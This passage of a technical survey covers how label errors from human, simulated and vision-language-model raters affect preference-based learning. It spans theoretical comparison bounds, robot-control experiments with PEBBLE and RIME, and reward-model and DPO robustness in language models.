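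To get closer, the learner has to combine several answers before each step. El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues analyse a version that asks N times about the same pair and adds up the answers. The number of comparisons it needs to reach steepness η grows as k²/η⁴, compared with k/η² for a fixed edge. On the artificial problem, it used 170,000 comparisons with k = 5 and 43 million with k = 80, because the theory required 500 to 8,000 answers per step. The researchers present the experiment as a check on the growth rate, not as a practical method.

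This bound applies only if the rater gives a confidence score between −1 and 1 and keeps it close to zero on near ties, so that doubtful answers add little to the sum. It doesn't cover plain "A" or "B" answers, which always count in full. The number of answers needed on a pair grows as 1/Δ with suitable scores, but as 1/Δ² with plain answers. In the example derived from the Bradley–Terry model, the rater reports the exact choice probability. This rater never gets the direction wrong, so one question per pair would be enough.

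Chen and colleagues have the sharpest results for plain answers. Their method compares the current option x with nearby options x + hu, where u is a random direction and h is a small distance. It gives each direction a plus or minus sign according to the answer, then averages the signed directions. The result points along the gradient. A larger h produces bigger gaps and clearer answers, but the method then measures the slope over a longer distance and so less accurately at x.

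With the best compromise, the number of comparisons needed to estimate the gradient to within η grows as d²/η⁴, where d is the number of dimensions, or as d²/η³ if the curvature also changes smoothly. Chen and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these powers of d and η, even if it knows the noise model exactly. Using the estimates to climb until the gradient's magnitude is η takes on the order of d²/η⁶ or d²/η⁵ comparisons, respectively. For a fixed target measured in utility, these totals also grow as 1/β², so halving β again quadruples the number of comparisons.

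### Problems with a single peak

Many of the older results concern convex problems, in which the learner minimises a bowl-shaped function, so utility has no local optimum other than the best one. In a strongly convex problem, the bowl is also curved everywhere, with no nearly flat stretches. Theorems can then guarantee a small shortfall in utility, and the learner needs fewer comparisons.

*Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) gave the first lower bounds and an algorithm for strongly convex problems that nearly reaches them. The algorithm searches along one coordinate at a time and, in Nowak's account, takes a majority vote at each comparison. If the rater's edge over chance is fixed, the shortfall decreases exponentially in a power of the number of comparisons. If the edge shrinks in proportion to the gap between the two options, the shortfall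 after n comparisons in d dimensions falls only to about √(d³/n).

*Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2022) extended the theory to noise models that the learner does not fully know. If the rater's edge over chance shrinks near a tie as the gap to the power q, the number of comparisons needed to reach a shortfall of η grows as 1/η^(4q) on smooth convex problems and 1/η^(2q) on strongly convex ones. The Bradley–Terry model has q = 1. A rater who almost ignores small differences has a higher q, and the number of comparisons rises very quickly with q. The learner must still know q and two constants to set up the method.

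| Landscape | Rater | Growth in comparisons | Effect of halving η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | Fixed edge p | (d/p²)·log(1/η) | Adds a constant |
| Convex | Fixed edge p | d/(p²η) | 2 times |
| Any smooth | Fixed edge p | k/(p²η²) | 4 times |
| Strongly convex | Bradley–Terry | d³/η² | 4 times |
| Convex | Bradley–Terry | d³/η⁴ | 16 times |
| Any smooth | Confidence scores | k²/η⁴ | 16 times |
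| Any smooth | Bradley–Terry | d²/η⁶ or d²/η⁵ | 64 or 32 times |

η means the shortfall in utility in the convex entries and steepness in the others. The convex entries also leave out some logarithmic factors. On a rounded peak, halving the steepness reduces the shortfall to a quarter, so the gap between the last row and the convex ones is smaller than it looks.

Asking raters for numerical scores would not avoid the problem. Jamieson and colleagues found the same convergence rate for noisy scores as for comparisons. According to Nowak, scores could improve on comparisons by at most a factor that depends only on the dimension d. Comparisons achieve a shortfall of √(d³/n), and no method can guarantee one much below √(d²/n) from noisy scores.

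### Knowing and not knowing the noise model

A learner that knows the noise model can recover the size of a gap as well as its direction. In the method from *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* (Chayti, El Bakkali and Saadi, 2026), the learner repeats a comparison until the answer changes. If the rater says B three times and then A, the estimate of βΔ is 1 + ½ + ⅓ ≈ 1.8 in favour of B. Under Bradley–Terry noise, the average of such estimates is exactly βΔ.

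The method depends heavily on its assumptions. If a rater always repeated their first answer, the learner would never stop asking. If the rater also slips on 5% of questions regardless of the gap, the estimates can't average more than about 2.9, even for the clearest pairs. Even when the assumptions hold, Chayti and colleagues' bound is higher than the best one for noisy scores by a factor of d/κ², where κ is β times the largest gap in the comparisons. When κ is small, this factor grows as 1/κ², which is the square law again.

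*Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, 2026) requires only the slope of the noise model at a tie, which is β/4 for Bradley–Terry. It studies convex problems that may change from round to round, and counts the loss from both options in each comparison, as a company might if its users have to see both. Over T rounds, the total loss relative to the best fixed option grows at most as T^(3/4), so halving the average loss can take 16 times as many rounds. For smooth, strongly convex problems, the total grows roughly as √T, and halving the average can take four times as many.

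Zhang and Ying's *Sign-SZPO* drops this requirement for a learner that trains a policy. In each round, the learner perturbs the policy at random, collects N comparisons between the behaviour of the old and new versions, and uses the majority only to decide whether to step along the perturbation or against it. Multiplying the number of rounds by the comparisons per round gives a total that grows as d³/(β²η⁶) for Bradley–Terry noise, with the same dependence on β and η as in Chen and colleagues' general result.

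Comparisons in this setting can also be wrong because a worse policy can do better by chance in a single episode. Showing the rater a batch of episodes from each policy reduces the effect of chance, but Zhang and Ying note that people may not be able to judge a large batch accurately.

When outcomes vary by chance or across prompts, even a rater who never errs can also fail to reveal which option is better on average. Chen and colleagues prove this with an example that can be adapted to chatbots. Suppose a change to a model raises utility by 3 on half of all prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half. An error-free rater prefers the new version on exactly half the prompts. The rater would do the same if the change raised utility by 1 and lowered it by 3, so no number of error-free comparisons can show whether the change raises average utility. Under Bradley–Terry noise with β = 1, the new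 version wins 61% of comparisons in the first case and 39% in the second, because raters are more consistent about large differences. Taking a majority vote on each prompt would remove this information, which is another reason to prefer collecting one answer per prompt on many prompts.

### Reaching level ground is not reaching the best option

Outside convex problems, these guarantees only cover reaching a point where the slope is zero. That point may be a local optimum far worse than the best option, and more comparisons or better raters do not extend the guarantee. *Finding Stationary Points by Comparisons* (2026) explains this limit by noting that finding the best option overall is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method can do it efficiently. The factor 1/(4p²) is therefore how many times more comparisons are needed to make the same progress toward a nearby local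 optimum as with a perfect rater. It leaves out any benefit from a wrong answer that happens to move the search to a better optimum.

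## Measured losses in simulated control tasks

A simulated control task has a reward function, so a simulated rater can compare two clips by total reward and reverse a chosen share ε of its answers. The learner sees only these answers, and the experimenter scores the final policy with the true reward. Such experiments can test whether errors increase the number of comparisons needed by as much as a factor of 1/(1−2ε)².

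### PEBBLE with uniform flips

Many of these studies start from PEBBLE, a method from 2021. A simulated robot first explores without a reward, then alternates between practising and collecting comparisons. The method fits three reward models to these comparisons. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) measured PEBBLE's performance under uniform flips when it selected the pairs on which its reward models disagreed most. The table shows averages over five runs. The Walker and Quadruped tasks use walking robots and have returns of up to about 1,000. The other two tasks use a robot arm.

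| Task | Comparisons | No errors | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (return) | 500 | 877 | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| Quadruped (return) | 2,000 | 620 | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| Button Press (success) | 10,000 | 100% | 93% | 22% | 18% |
| Hammer (success) | 20,000 | 37% | 37% | 20% | 16% |

The error-free results come from separate runs in the same study. Results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation for Walker of 252 at 20% errors and 172 at 30%, but the tasks clearly differ in how much error they tolerate. At 10% errors, Quadruped lost half its return and Button Press lost almost nothing, but Button Press collapsed at 20%.

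Doubling the number of comparisons raised Walker's return from 490 to 656 at a 20% error rate and from 230 to 431 at 30%. Quadruped gained about 40 points at both error rates, and Button Press gained only four or five percentage points.

By the square law, a rise from 10% to 20% errors requires 1.8 times as many comparisons, and a rise from 20% to 30% requires 2.25 times as many, so doubling the comparisons should roughly make up for either. On Walker it did, given how much the runs varied. The return was 656 with 1,000 comparisons and 20% errors, close to the 749 with 500 comparisons and 10% errors. It was 431 with 1,000 comparisons and 30% errors, close to the 490 with 500 comparisons and 20% errors. On Button Press, doubling the comparisons at 20% errors gave 26% success, far below the 93% at 10% errors. This may be because the learner produces the clips that the rater compares. If early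 errors lead to a policy that never presses the button, the rater has no successful clips to choose, and later comparisons are less informative.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) found a similar difference between tasks when learning the costs of unsafe behaviour from comparisons. Flipping 30% of the labels multiplied the distance between the learned and true cost distributions by 4.9 in robot navigation, but only by 1.6 in driving. In navigation, the study's new method was much more accurate than a standard Bradley–Terry fit on clean labels (a distance of 16.8 against 42.7), but slightly less accurate at 30% flips (82.8 against 79.6). A method that is more accurate on clean labels may therefore not be more accurate at realistic error rates.

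### Filtering suspect labels

Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so if a partly trained reward model assigns a label a very low probability, the label may well be wrong. RIME, a method Cheng and colleagues built on PEBBLE, uses these probabilities to filter the comparisons.

For each label, RIME computes the loss −ln q, where q is the probability the reward model gives to that answer. It keeps labels whose loss is below the threshold

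−ln ρ + ρ/2 + c·s,

where ρ is the largest loss among the labels used in the previous update and s is the standard deviation of the losses. The multiplier c falls from 3 to 1 during training, so the filter is lenient at first and stricter later. If q is below one in a thousand, RIME reverses the label and uses it. It leaves out everything in between.

The threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on Button Press. At those values, RIME discarded labels with q below 38% and 49% respectively, so on Button Press the reward model learned almost entirely from labels that already matched its own predictions. This is risky if the model starts out badly wrong, so RIME first trains it to predict the bonus the robot receives for exploring, a step Cheng and colleagues call a warm start.

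With the same numbers of comparisons as in the PEBBLE table, RIME achieved the following results.

| Task | 10% | 20% | 30% | 30%, twice the comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 |
| Quadruped | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 |
| Button Press | 99.9% | 92% | 39% | 80% |
| Hammer | 47% | 41% | 2% | not reported |

RIME's largest gain over PEBBLE was on Button Press at a 20% error rate, where success rose from 22% to 92%. At a 30% error rate and without extra comparisons, RIME did no better than PEBBLE on Quadruped and worse on Hammer. The two methods performed about the same on Cheetah, a running robot, averaging 602 and 605 across five error rates.

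Most of the gain on Button Press came from the filter. With 20,000 comparisons, 30% of them mislabeled, the filter alone raised success from 22% to 65%, the warm start alone raised it to 26%, and the two together raised it to 80%. On Walker, neither helped much without the other. A simpler filter, which drops up to 30% of the labels with the largest losses, did nearly as well as RIME on Button Press (74%) but not on Walker, where it scored 572 against RIME's 741.

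Collecting more comparisons helped little once the error rate reached 40%. At that rate, RIME scored 498 on Walker with 1,000 comparisons and 555 with 10,000. By the square law, those 10,000 comparisons should be worth more than four times as much as 1,000 comparisons with 35% errors, yet RIME scored 647 with the smaller set. With 10,000 random labels, RIME scored 217, so a score around 200 is no evidence that a learner has gained anything from the rater.

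Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. Each student gave 100 answers per method without knowing which method had produced the clips. Nearly 40% of the answers contradicted a reward function written by experts, but RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. If every answer had been equally likely to be flipped at that rate, 100 comparisons would be worth about four error-free ones. Four comparisons seem too few to teach a backflip, so the students' errors were probably much less harmful than uniform flips, or some of them were reasonable judgements by another standard.

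Li and colleagues later got lower scores for RIME on Walker than Cheng and colleagues had reported. With 1,000 comparisons and uniform flips, RIME scored 633, 363 and 120 at error rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, compared with 894, 741 and 498 in the earlier report. PEBBLE scored 563, 535 and 127 in Li and colleagues' tests, so RIME's filter had no consistent advantage on Walker. RIME kept its advantage on Button Press, where its return at 30% errors was 2,782 and PEBBLE's was 259.

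### Adding information from other sources

A learner depends less on its raters if it can learn about the task in other ways. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models, each of which selects the 60% of labels in a batch to which it assigns the highest probability and passes them to the next model for training. Because no model selects its own data, a model's mistakes are less likely to reinforce themselves. The robot also learns from one to three expert demonstrations, which initially supply half of the policy's training data and later a quarter. With 40% of labels flipped, the method succeeded up to 90% of the time on robot-arm tasks, averaged over five runs. On the hardest of the three tasks, it beat other methods that had the same demonstrations by about 70 percentage points, so the demonstrations alone do not explain the result.

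*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) starts from a rough reward, such as a designer's best guess, and uses comparisons only to learn a correction to it. The paper reports that this helps most when comparisons are scarce or noisy.

Pre-training on unlabelled data may have the same effect. The method in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* first learns how the robot's actions affect its future states, then uses comparisons to adjust the pre-trained networks and find a list of 50 or 100 numbers that specifies the task. With 2,000 comparisons and five runs, performance on Quadruped declined only gradually as the flip rate rose to 20%. This fits a separate experiment in which cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 reduced the return by only about 10%. By the square law, 2,000 comparisons with 20% flips are equivalent to 720 error-free ones, so a learner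 that can manage with 200 should lose little performance. Performance dropped as the flip rate approached 50%, where labels carry no information.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Uniform flips hurt performance more than several other kinds of imperfect answer. When Cheng and colleagues had the simulated rater declare ties on close pairs, or skip pairs in which both clips were poor, PEBBLE did about as well as with perfect answers. A rater who gave more weight to the end of each clip reduced the return on Walker only from 877 to 763.

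Li and colleagues studied wrong answers that depend on the content of the clips. They tested eight patterns of error at rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, with five runs each. They used 1,000 comparisons for Walker and Cheetah and 4,000 for Quadruped. The table gives RIME's returns at a 30% error rate.

| Pairs the rater gets wrong | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair, at random (uniform flips) | 363 | 473 | 313 |
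| Similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Clips that are similar after compression by a neural network | 663 | 369 | 230 |
| Clips with different joint torques | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs with the smallest predicted gap | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar clips with a small predicted gap | 369 | 295 | 156 |
| Clips that are similar after compression, with a small predicted gap | 267 | 433 | 150 |
| Clips with different torques and a small predicted gap | 338 | 403 | 130 |
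| Pairs where the wrong answer best fits the reward model | 550 | 408 | 85 |

The predicted gap is the difference in utility according to the learner's current reward model. At this error rate, every pattern lowered the return more than uniform flips did on Cheetah and Quadruped, but six of the eight lowered it less on Walker. Across all three robots and all four error rates, the patterned errors gave a lower return than uniform flips in 65 of 96 cases. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so the count is more informative than any single entry.

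The contrast was sharper on Button Press, where Li and colleagues used 20,000 comparisons. All three raters had a 40% error rate, but RIME's return was 1,238 when the errors were uniform flips, 2,907 when they depended on how far the robot's hand moved, and 68 when they fell on the pairs with the smallest predicted gap.

The filter misses errors on pairs with a small predicted gap because a wrong label there barely changes the loss. If the reward model gives each answer a probability of 50%, the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 whether the label is right or wrong. That is below the thresholds of 0.97 and 0.71 that RIME settled on in Cheng and colleagues' runs, so the filter would keep both. Uniform flips also hit pairs on which the model is confident, where a wrong label produces a high loss. The small-gap errors also shift as the model learns, since they always fall on the pairs about which it is currently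 least sure. These may be pairs whose true gap is large but which the model has not yet learned to rank, so it loses the answers that would have taught it most.

This pattern is harsher than ordinary human uncertainty, though, because the simulated rater gets every selected pair wrong instead of guessing. A learner can average out guesses, but it learns the reverse of the truth from answers that are always wrong. For the pattern that combines torques with a small predicted gap, Li and colleagues also tried several weightings for each robot and error rate, then reported the "optimum" one. If that means the most damaging, the comparison with uniform flips is somewhat unfair.

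Errors are much easier to handle when their pattern is known. For errors on similar clips, Li and colleagues trained RIME on Walker using only the least similar pairs. Excluding a share of pairs equal to the known error rate consistently beat ordinary RIME. Keeping only the least similar half, which doesn't require knowing the error rate, still helped at 30% and 40% errors. A developer who suspects that raters struggle with a certain kind of pair can test this on pairs with known answers, then give that kind less weight.

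### When no filter works better

Li and colleagues also compared RIME, which uses a filter, with three methods that don't: PEBBLE; RUNE, which adds a bonus for exploring where the reward models disagree; and SURF, which uses its own reward model to label extra pairs. They write that RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. The final returns in their tables give lower figures of 81%, 50% and 28%. If all four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time, so neither set of figures shows that filtering is harmful.

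Comparing RIME with PEBBLE alone is fairer. Across uniform flips and the seven other error patterns on which Li and colleagues ran both methods, PEBBLE had the higher return in 19 of 32 cases on Cheetah, 11 of 32 on Walker and 4 of 32 on Quadruped. On Cheetah, with 40% errors on pairs with a small predicted gap, PEBBLE scored 188 and RIME scored 2. When the errors fell on pairs that were also similar, PEBBLE scored 280 and RIME scored zero.

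A filter makes the data worse if it keeps wrong labels and discards correct ones. SURF often did worst of the four, and Li and colleagues suggest a related cause: a reward model trained on wrong labels repeats the mistakes in the extra labels it produces. Running the same learner without a filter, on labels from the actual raters, is a useful check before relying on one.

### Vision-language models as raters

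Li and colleagues then replaced the simulated rater with Qwen 2.5 VL, a family of models that take images and text as input. The models compared pairs of images from two tasks. In CartPole, the agent has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, and returns closer to zero are better. In Soccer, a robot arm has to move a ball into a goal, and higher returns are better. For comparison, Li and colleagues also trained agents with uniform flips at each model's measured error rate. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

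| Task | Model size | Error rate | Return with the model's labels | Return with uniform flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7 | 46% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole | 32 | 7% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole | 72 | 1% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer | 7 | 46% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer | 32 | 36% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer | 72 | 30% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model mislabeled 46% of CartPole pairs, but an agent trained on its labels still learned to balance the pole fairly well. With uniform flips at the same rate, the agent couldn't do the task. By the square law, such flips would require about 140 times as many comparisons as error-free labels. Li and colleagues explain that most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, such as a pole leaning slightly left and one leaning slightly right. A rater who guessed on the 92% of pairs that were almost tied and correctly labeled the 8% that were clear would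 also have a 46% error rate, but the clear pairs matter most for learning to keep the pole up.

The 32-billion-parameter model had an error rate of only 7% on CartPole, yet its agent did worse than the one trained with uniform flips, so a model's errors may not always be milder than random ones. Each of the larger models had only one training run, so this difference could be due to chance. Li and colleagues also report that the agent trained with the smallest model learned faster than those trained with the stronger ones, but ended with the lowest return of the three.

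The agent did not learn to solve Soccer with any of the models. Some of the models' mistakes on this task were on pairs with a large difference in utility. In one, the ball was already in the goal, but the model described it as out of view. A developer deciding whether a rater with a high error rate is usable therefore needs to know how many of its mistakes are on such pairs. A test set with known utility gaps can provide this count.

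### High test accuracy and a failed policy

Even a very low error rate can coincide with a bad policy, and test accuracy, the usual check on a reward model, may not reveal the problem. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on fixed sets of up to 52,326 comparisons between clips from an expert policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in. With several kinds of imperfect rater, including one who flipped 10% of labels, test accuracy stayed high while the policy's performance fell sharply.

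A Bradley–Terry rater with β = 1 mislabelled only 2.7% to 2.9% of pairs. Uniform flips at that rate would increase the number of comparisons needed by only about 13%. The reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policy performed far worse than with perfect labels. Collecting more comparisons from this rater made the policy even worse, although the error rate hardly changed.

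Test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test pairs came from the same kind of clips as the training pairs. As a policy trains to earn a high score, it reaches situations those clips do not cover. In a task where a robot feeds a patient, Tien and colleagues compared the learned rewards with the true one. On the original clips, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165). In the situations the policies reached during training, the reward learned from noisy labels was further away (0.164 against 0.130).

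Preference learning sometimes failed even without rater error. A reward model for a reaching task, trained on 52,326 error-free comparisons, ranked 96.6% of test pairs correctly, but the robot trained on it succeeded only 10% of the time, compared with 83% when trained on the true reward. The robot had learned to fold its arm and spin, because fast movement happened to correlate with higher reward in the training clips. Noise made such failures worse, especially when the reward model's inputs included features irrelevant to the task.

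These experiments used fixed data, so no rater ever saw the spinning robot. PEBBLE keeps collecting comparisons on the policy's current behaviour, which gives raters a chance to reject behaviour like this. A developer with a fixed dataset can do something similar by collecting new comparisons on clips from the finished policy and checking whether the reward model still agrees with the raters on those clips.

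## Measured losses in language models

Chatbot replies have no built-in reward function like those in simulated control tasks, so some researchers treat a large reward model's scores as the true utility, use them to label pairs, and reverse some of the labels. Others reverse a share of people's labels and measure how often the trained model agrees with labels left unchanged. Two 2024 studies, one of each type, seem to contradict each other. In one, raising the error rate by ten percentage points could lower performance by 30 points. In the other, reward models hardly got worse until 30–40% of labels were wrong.

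### Two studies from 2024

Gao and colleagues measured the quality of policies on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant. They trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. A model with 770 million parameters wrote four pairs of replies to each prompt. Simulated raters labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained the smaller model on the labels with DPO. Its win rate was the share of test prompts on which the reward model scored its reply above one from the same model before DPO.

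Additional labeling errors lowered the win rate more when the error rate was already high. Below a 30% error rate, a ten-point increase in errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, as the labels became close to random, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained policy still won more than half the time at 45% errors but less than half at 50%, so training on random labels made it worse.

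Gao and colleagues found no significant difference in win rate between uniform flips, Bradley–Terry noise and bell-curve errors in a rater's scores at the same error rate. This is surprising because Bradley–Terry errors fall mostly on close pairs and lose less utility than uniform flips. The win rate may not show this difference, since it counts narrow and wide wins equally. Values of β do not transfer between tasks, because in their settings β = 1 corresponded to an error rate of about 21% on summaries and 29% on dialogue.

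The kind of noise did matter for filtering. The filter kept only pairs on which the Bradley–Terry model gave one reply at least an 80% chance of winning. This removed over half the data but improved the policy under Bradley–Terry and bell-curve noise. It did not help with uniform flips, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. The filter used utility gaps from the same large model that defined the ground truth. A developer would probably gain less because they would have to estimate those gaps.

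Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models but no policies. They used four public datasets and four base models, flipped a share of the training labels, and concluded that performance was unaffected until the share reached 30–40%. The table shows each model's accuracy with 30% of labels flipped, as a percentage of its peak accuracy.

| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
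|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

These percentages make the losses look small, because a model that guesses is still right half the time. If a reward model's peak accuracy were 70%, guessing would retain 71% of it. Llama 2 retained 78.9% on HH-RLHF, which from that peak would mean falling to 55% accuracy and losing about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. A model that retained 95% would lose less than a fifth. Most of the reward models were therefore fairly robust, but not all. The chat version of Llama 2 did better on HH-RLHF, perhaps because Meta had already trained it on part of that dataset.

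The datasets may also have contained errors before any labels were flipped. If people had mislabelled 20% of pairs, flipping a random 30% of all labels would raise the error rate to 38%. Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements of chatbot replies, started with more errors than the others, because models trained on it became uncertain faster as the flip rate rose.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of HH-RLHF labels are wrong, which seems too high for random errors. If the errors were random, even a perfect judge would agree with only 61% of the labels, but Gao and colleagues list AI judges that agreed with 70–72% of labels from this dataset. The AI judges may share some of the raters' biases, or the estimate may count defensible preferences as errors.

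### Why rankings survive random flips

As long as ε is below one half, uniform flips shrink the average answer by the factor 1 − 2ε without changing its sign, so a reward model with enough data still ranks the pair correctly but predicts a smaller difference. With 30% flips, a 90% preference becomes 66%, because its margin over a coin toss shrinks from 40 points to 16, and the gap between the two scores falls from 2.2 to 0.66. Shen and colleagues observed this shrinkage as they flipped more labels. The reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% but mostly stayed on the right side of it.

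Under the square law, flipping 30% of labels has the same effect as dividing the number of comparisons by 6.25, or halving it 2.6 times. On SafeRLHF, Shen and colleagues found that doubling the data raised accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7%, so flipping 30% of labels should lower it by roughly 6% to 12%. The measured losses were 6% to 15% of peak accuracy. They were this small largely because the reward models gained little from extra data.

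Im and Li prove a similar result for DPO and related methods. They represent prompts as two clusters of points on a sphere, with a different answer correct for each cluster, and study training that stops early, as fine-tuning usually does. If the clusters are far enough apart, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly stays below a limit that does not depend on the error rate, provided that the edge over chance is at least a constant times

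((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N).

Here N is the number of comparisons and γ measures how tightly packed each cluster is. Apart from the logarithm, the required N grows as 1/p², as in the square law. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons reduces the required edge by a factor of about eight. Loosely packed clusters require more data. The theorem covers only the number of wrong rankings, not the quality of the replies a policy would write.

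*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models trained on ordinal ratings, which record how strongly a rater prefers one reply over another. The ratings had seven levels, from "significantly worse" through a tie to "significantly better". The researchers replaced a share of the ratings with random ones, trained a reward model based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and measured its ranking accuracy on two standard tests.

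| Ratings replaced at random | Flip rate with the same effect on the average | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

A random rating does less damage than a flipped one because it still favours the better reply three times in seven. Replacing half the ratings with random ones therefore reverses only about 21% of preferences and turns another 7% into ties. With three quarters replaced, the reward model kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing on RewardBench, so it degraded gradually, like the reward models of Shen and colleagues.

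Moving ratings up or down by one level did almost no harm. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every rating, RewardBench accuracy was 84.6%. It was 80.8% when they shifted three quarters of the ratings, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. A one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but never into its opposite, so robustness to this noise doesn't imply robustness to raters who pick the wrong reply.

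### Better calibration and worse information

Random flips can even improve a reward model's calibration. When a well-calibrated model assigns a 70% probability to one reply being better, that reply is better 70% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average difference between the predicted probability and the observed frequency. In the UltraFeedback experiment of Shen and colleagues, this error fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped.

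Calibration error can fall without the model learning anything more about the replies. Suppose a reward model trained on the original labels is right on 72% of pairs but has 90% confidence in its choices. Its calibration error is about 0.18. If it is trained with 30% of the labels flipped, it might be right on 70% of pairs with 61% confidence. It ranks fewer pairs correctly, but its calibration error halves because it is now underconfident by 9 points instead of overconfident by 18. A model that assigns 50% to every pair is perfectly calibrated when the pairs are in random order, but it can't improve a policy.

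A model that closely fits noisy labels predicts how often raters will choose a reply, including when they choose it by mistake. If 30% of labels are flipped, the correct prediction for a pair with an obvious answer is 70%. Policy training depends on how much better one reply is than the other, and the flips obscure most of that difference.

### From a ranking to a policy

The formula for DPO shows how a policy can get worse while the ranking stays correct. Suppose two replies start out equally likely and raters would all prefer the same one if they made no mistakes. With unlimited data and uniform flips, DPO multiplies the odds of the better reply by

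((1 − ε)/ε)^(1/b),

where b is the constant that holds the model near its starting point. Gao and colleagues used b = 0.5, which gives the following results.

| Error rate | Preference a reward model would learn | How often the policy gives the better reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 99% |
| 20% | 80% | 94% |
| 30% | 70% | 84% |
| 40% | 60% | 69% |
| 45% | 55% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

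The ranking is correct in every row but the last. The policy loses 5 points as errors rise from 10% to 20%, but 19 points as they rise from 40% to 50%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real prompts have many possible replies and limited data, but the loss accelerates much as it did in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. The two studies from 2024 are therefore compatible, since one measured whether replies were still ranked correctly and the other measured how much a policy gained from what it had learned.

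By the same formula, holding the model closer to its starting point should make results worse when errors are random, because a larger b shrinks the change further. Gao and colleagues found that doing this generally did not help and sometimes reduced the win rate. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, significantly reduced the win rate.

A policy trained against a separate reward model has the same problem if the penalty for leaving the starting point stays fixed. Rescaling the scores helps only partly, because flips compress large differences more than small ones. Without added flips, the score gap for a 99% preference is 2.1 times the gap for a 90% preference. With 30% of labels flipped, the ratio falls to 1.25, so training pushes the policy much less strongly from good replies toward excellent ones.

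An experiment in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) shows that test accuracy can fail to reflect a loss of information about preference strength. The method adds labels marking which of two preferences is stronger and uses them in DPO training. Flipping half of these extra labels removed all the information they carried but left the ordinary comparisons unchanged. The policy's win rate fell in both versions of the method, yet test accuracy rose slightly in one. The paper attributes the rise to the noise reducing overfitting.

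### How far a weaker reward model can take a policy

Measured ranking accuracy does give some indication of how much a policy can gain. If utilities and the reward model's errors both follow bell curves, picking the reply with the highest score from many candidates achieves a share

sin(π(a − ½))

of the gain possible with a perfect reward model, where a is the accuracy on random pairs. The share is 89% for a reward model with 85% accuracy, 71% at 75% and 45% at 65%. Each further drop of ten points in accuracy thus costs more than the last. If the reward model instead makes rare but very large mistakes, the loss can be much greater, because the highest score may belong to a bad reply. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* describes this as policy training amplifying the reward model's errors.

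*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared policies trained with reward models that were 65%, 75% and 85% accurate. The reward models came from different stages of training on 38,500 comparisons, so their accuracy varied without any added label errors. GPT-4o compared the policies' replies to 200 open-ended questions. The policy trained with the 85% model had a net advantage of only 4 percentage points over the one trained with the 75% model, which could easily be chance with so few questions. Its net advantage over the policy trained with the 65% model was 25 points.

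The less accurate reward models also gave less varied scores, which alone can slow a policy's learning. Lv and colleagues could not separate the two effects. They reduced the 25-point gap to 8 points by adding a small bonus to low scores when the policy's reasoning contained phrases such as "let me check", so the policy could improve considerably without more accurate judgements of its replies.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the study in which Bradley–Terry noise altered 33.6% of labels, also tested the effect of the amount of data. The researchers treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then used each small model to pick the best of up to 8,192 replies and recorded the largest gain in the large model's score across all numbers of candidates. This gain grew roughly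 as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, whether or not the labels contained errors.

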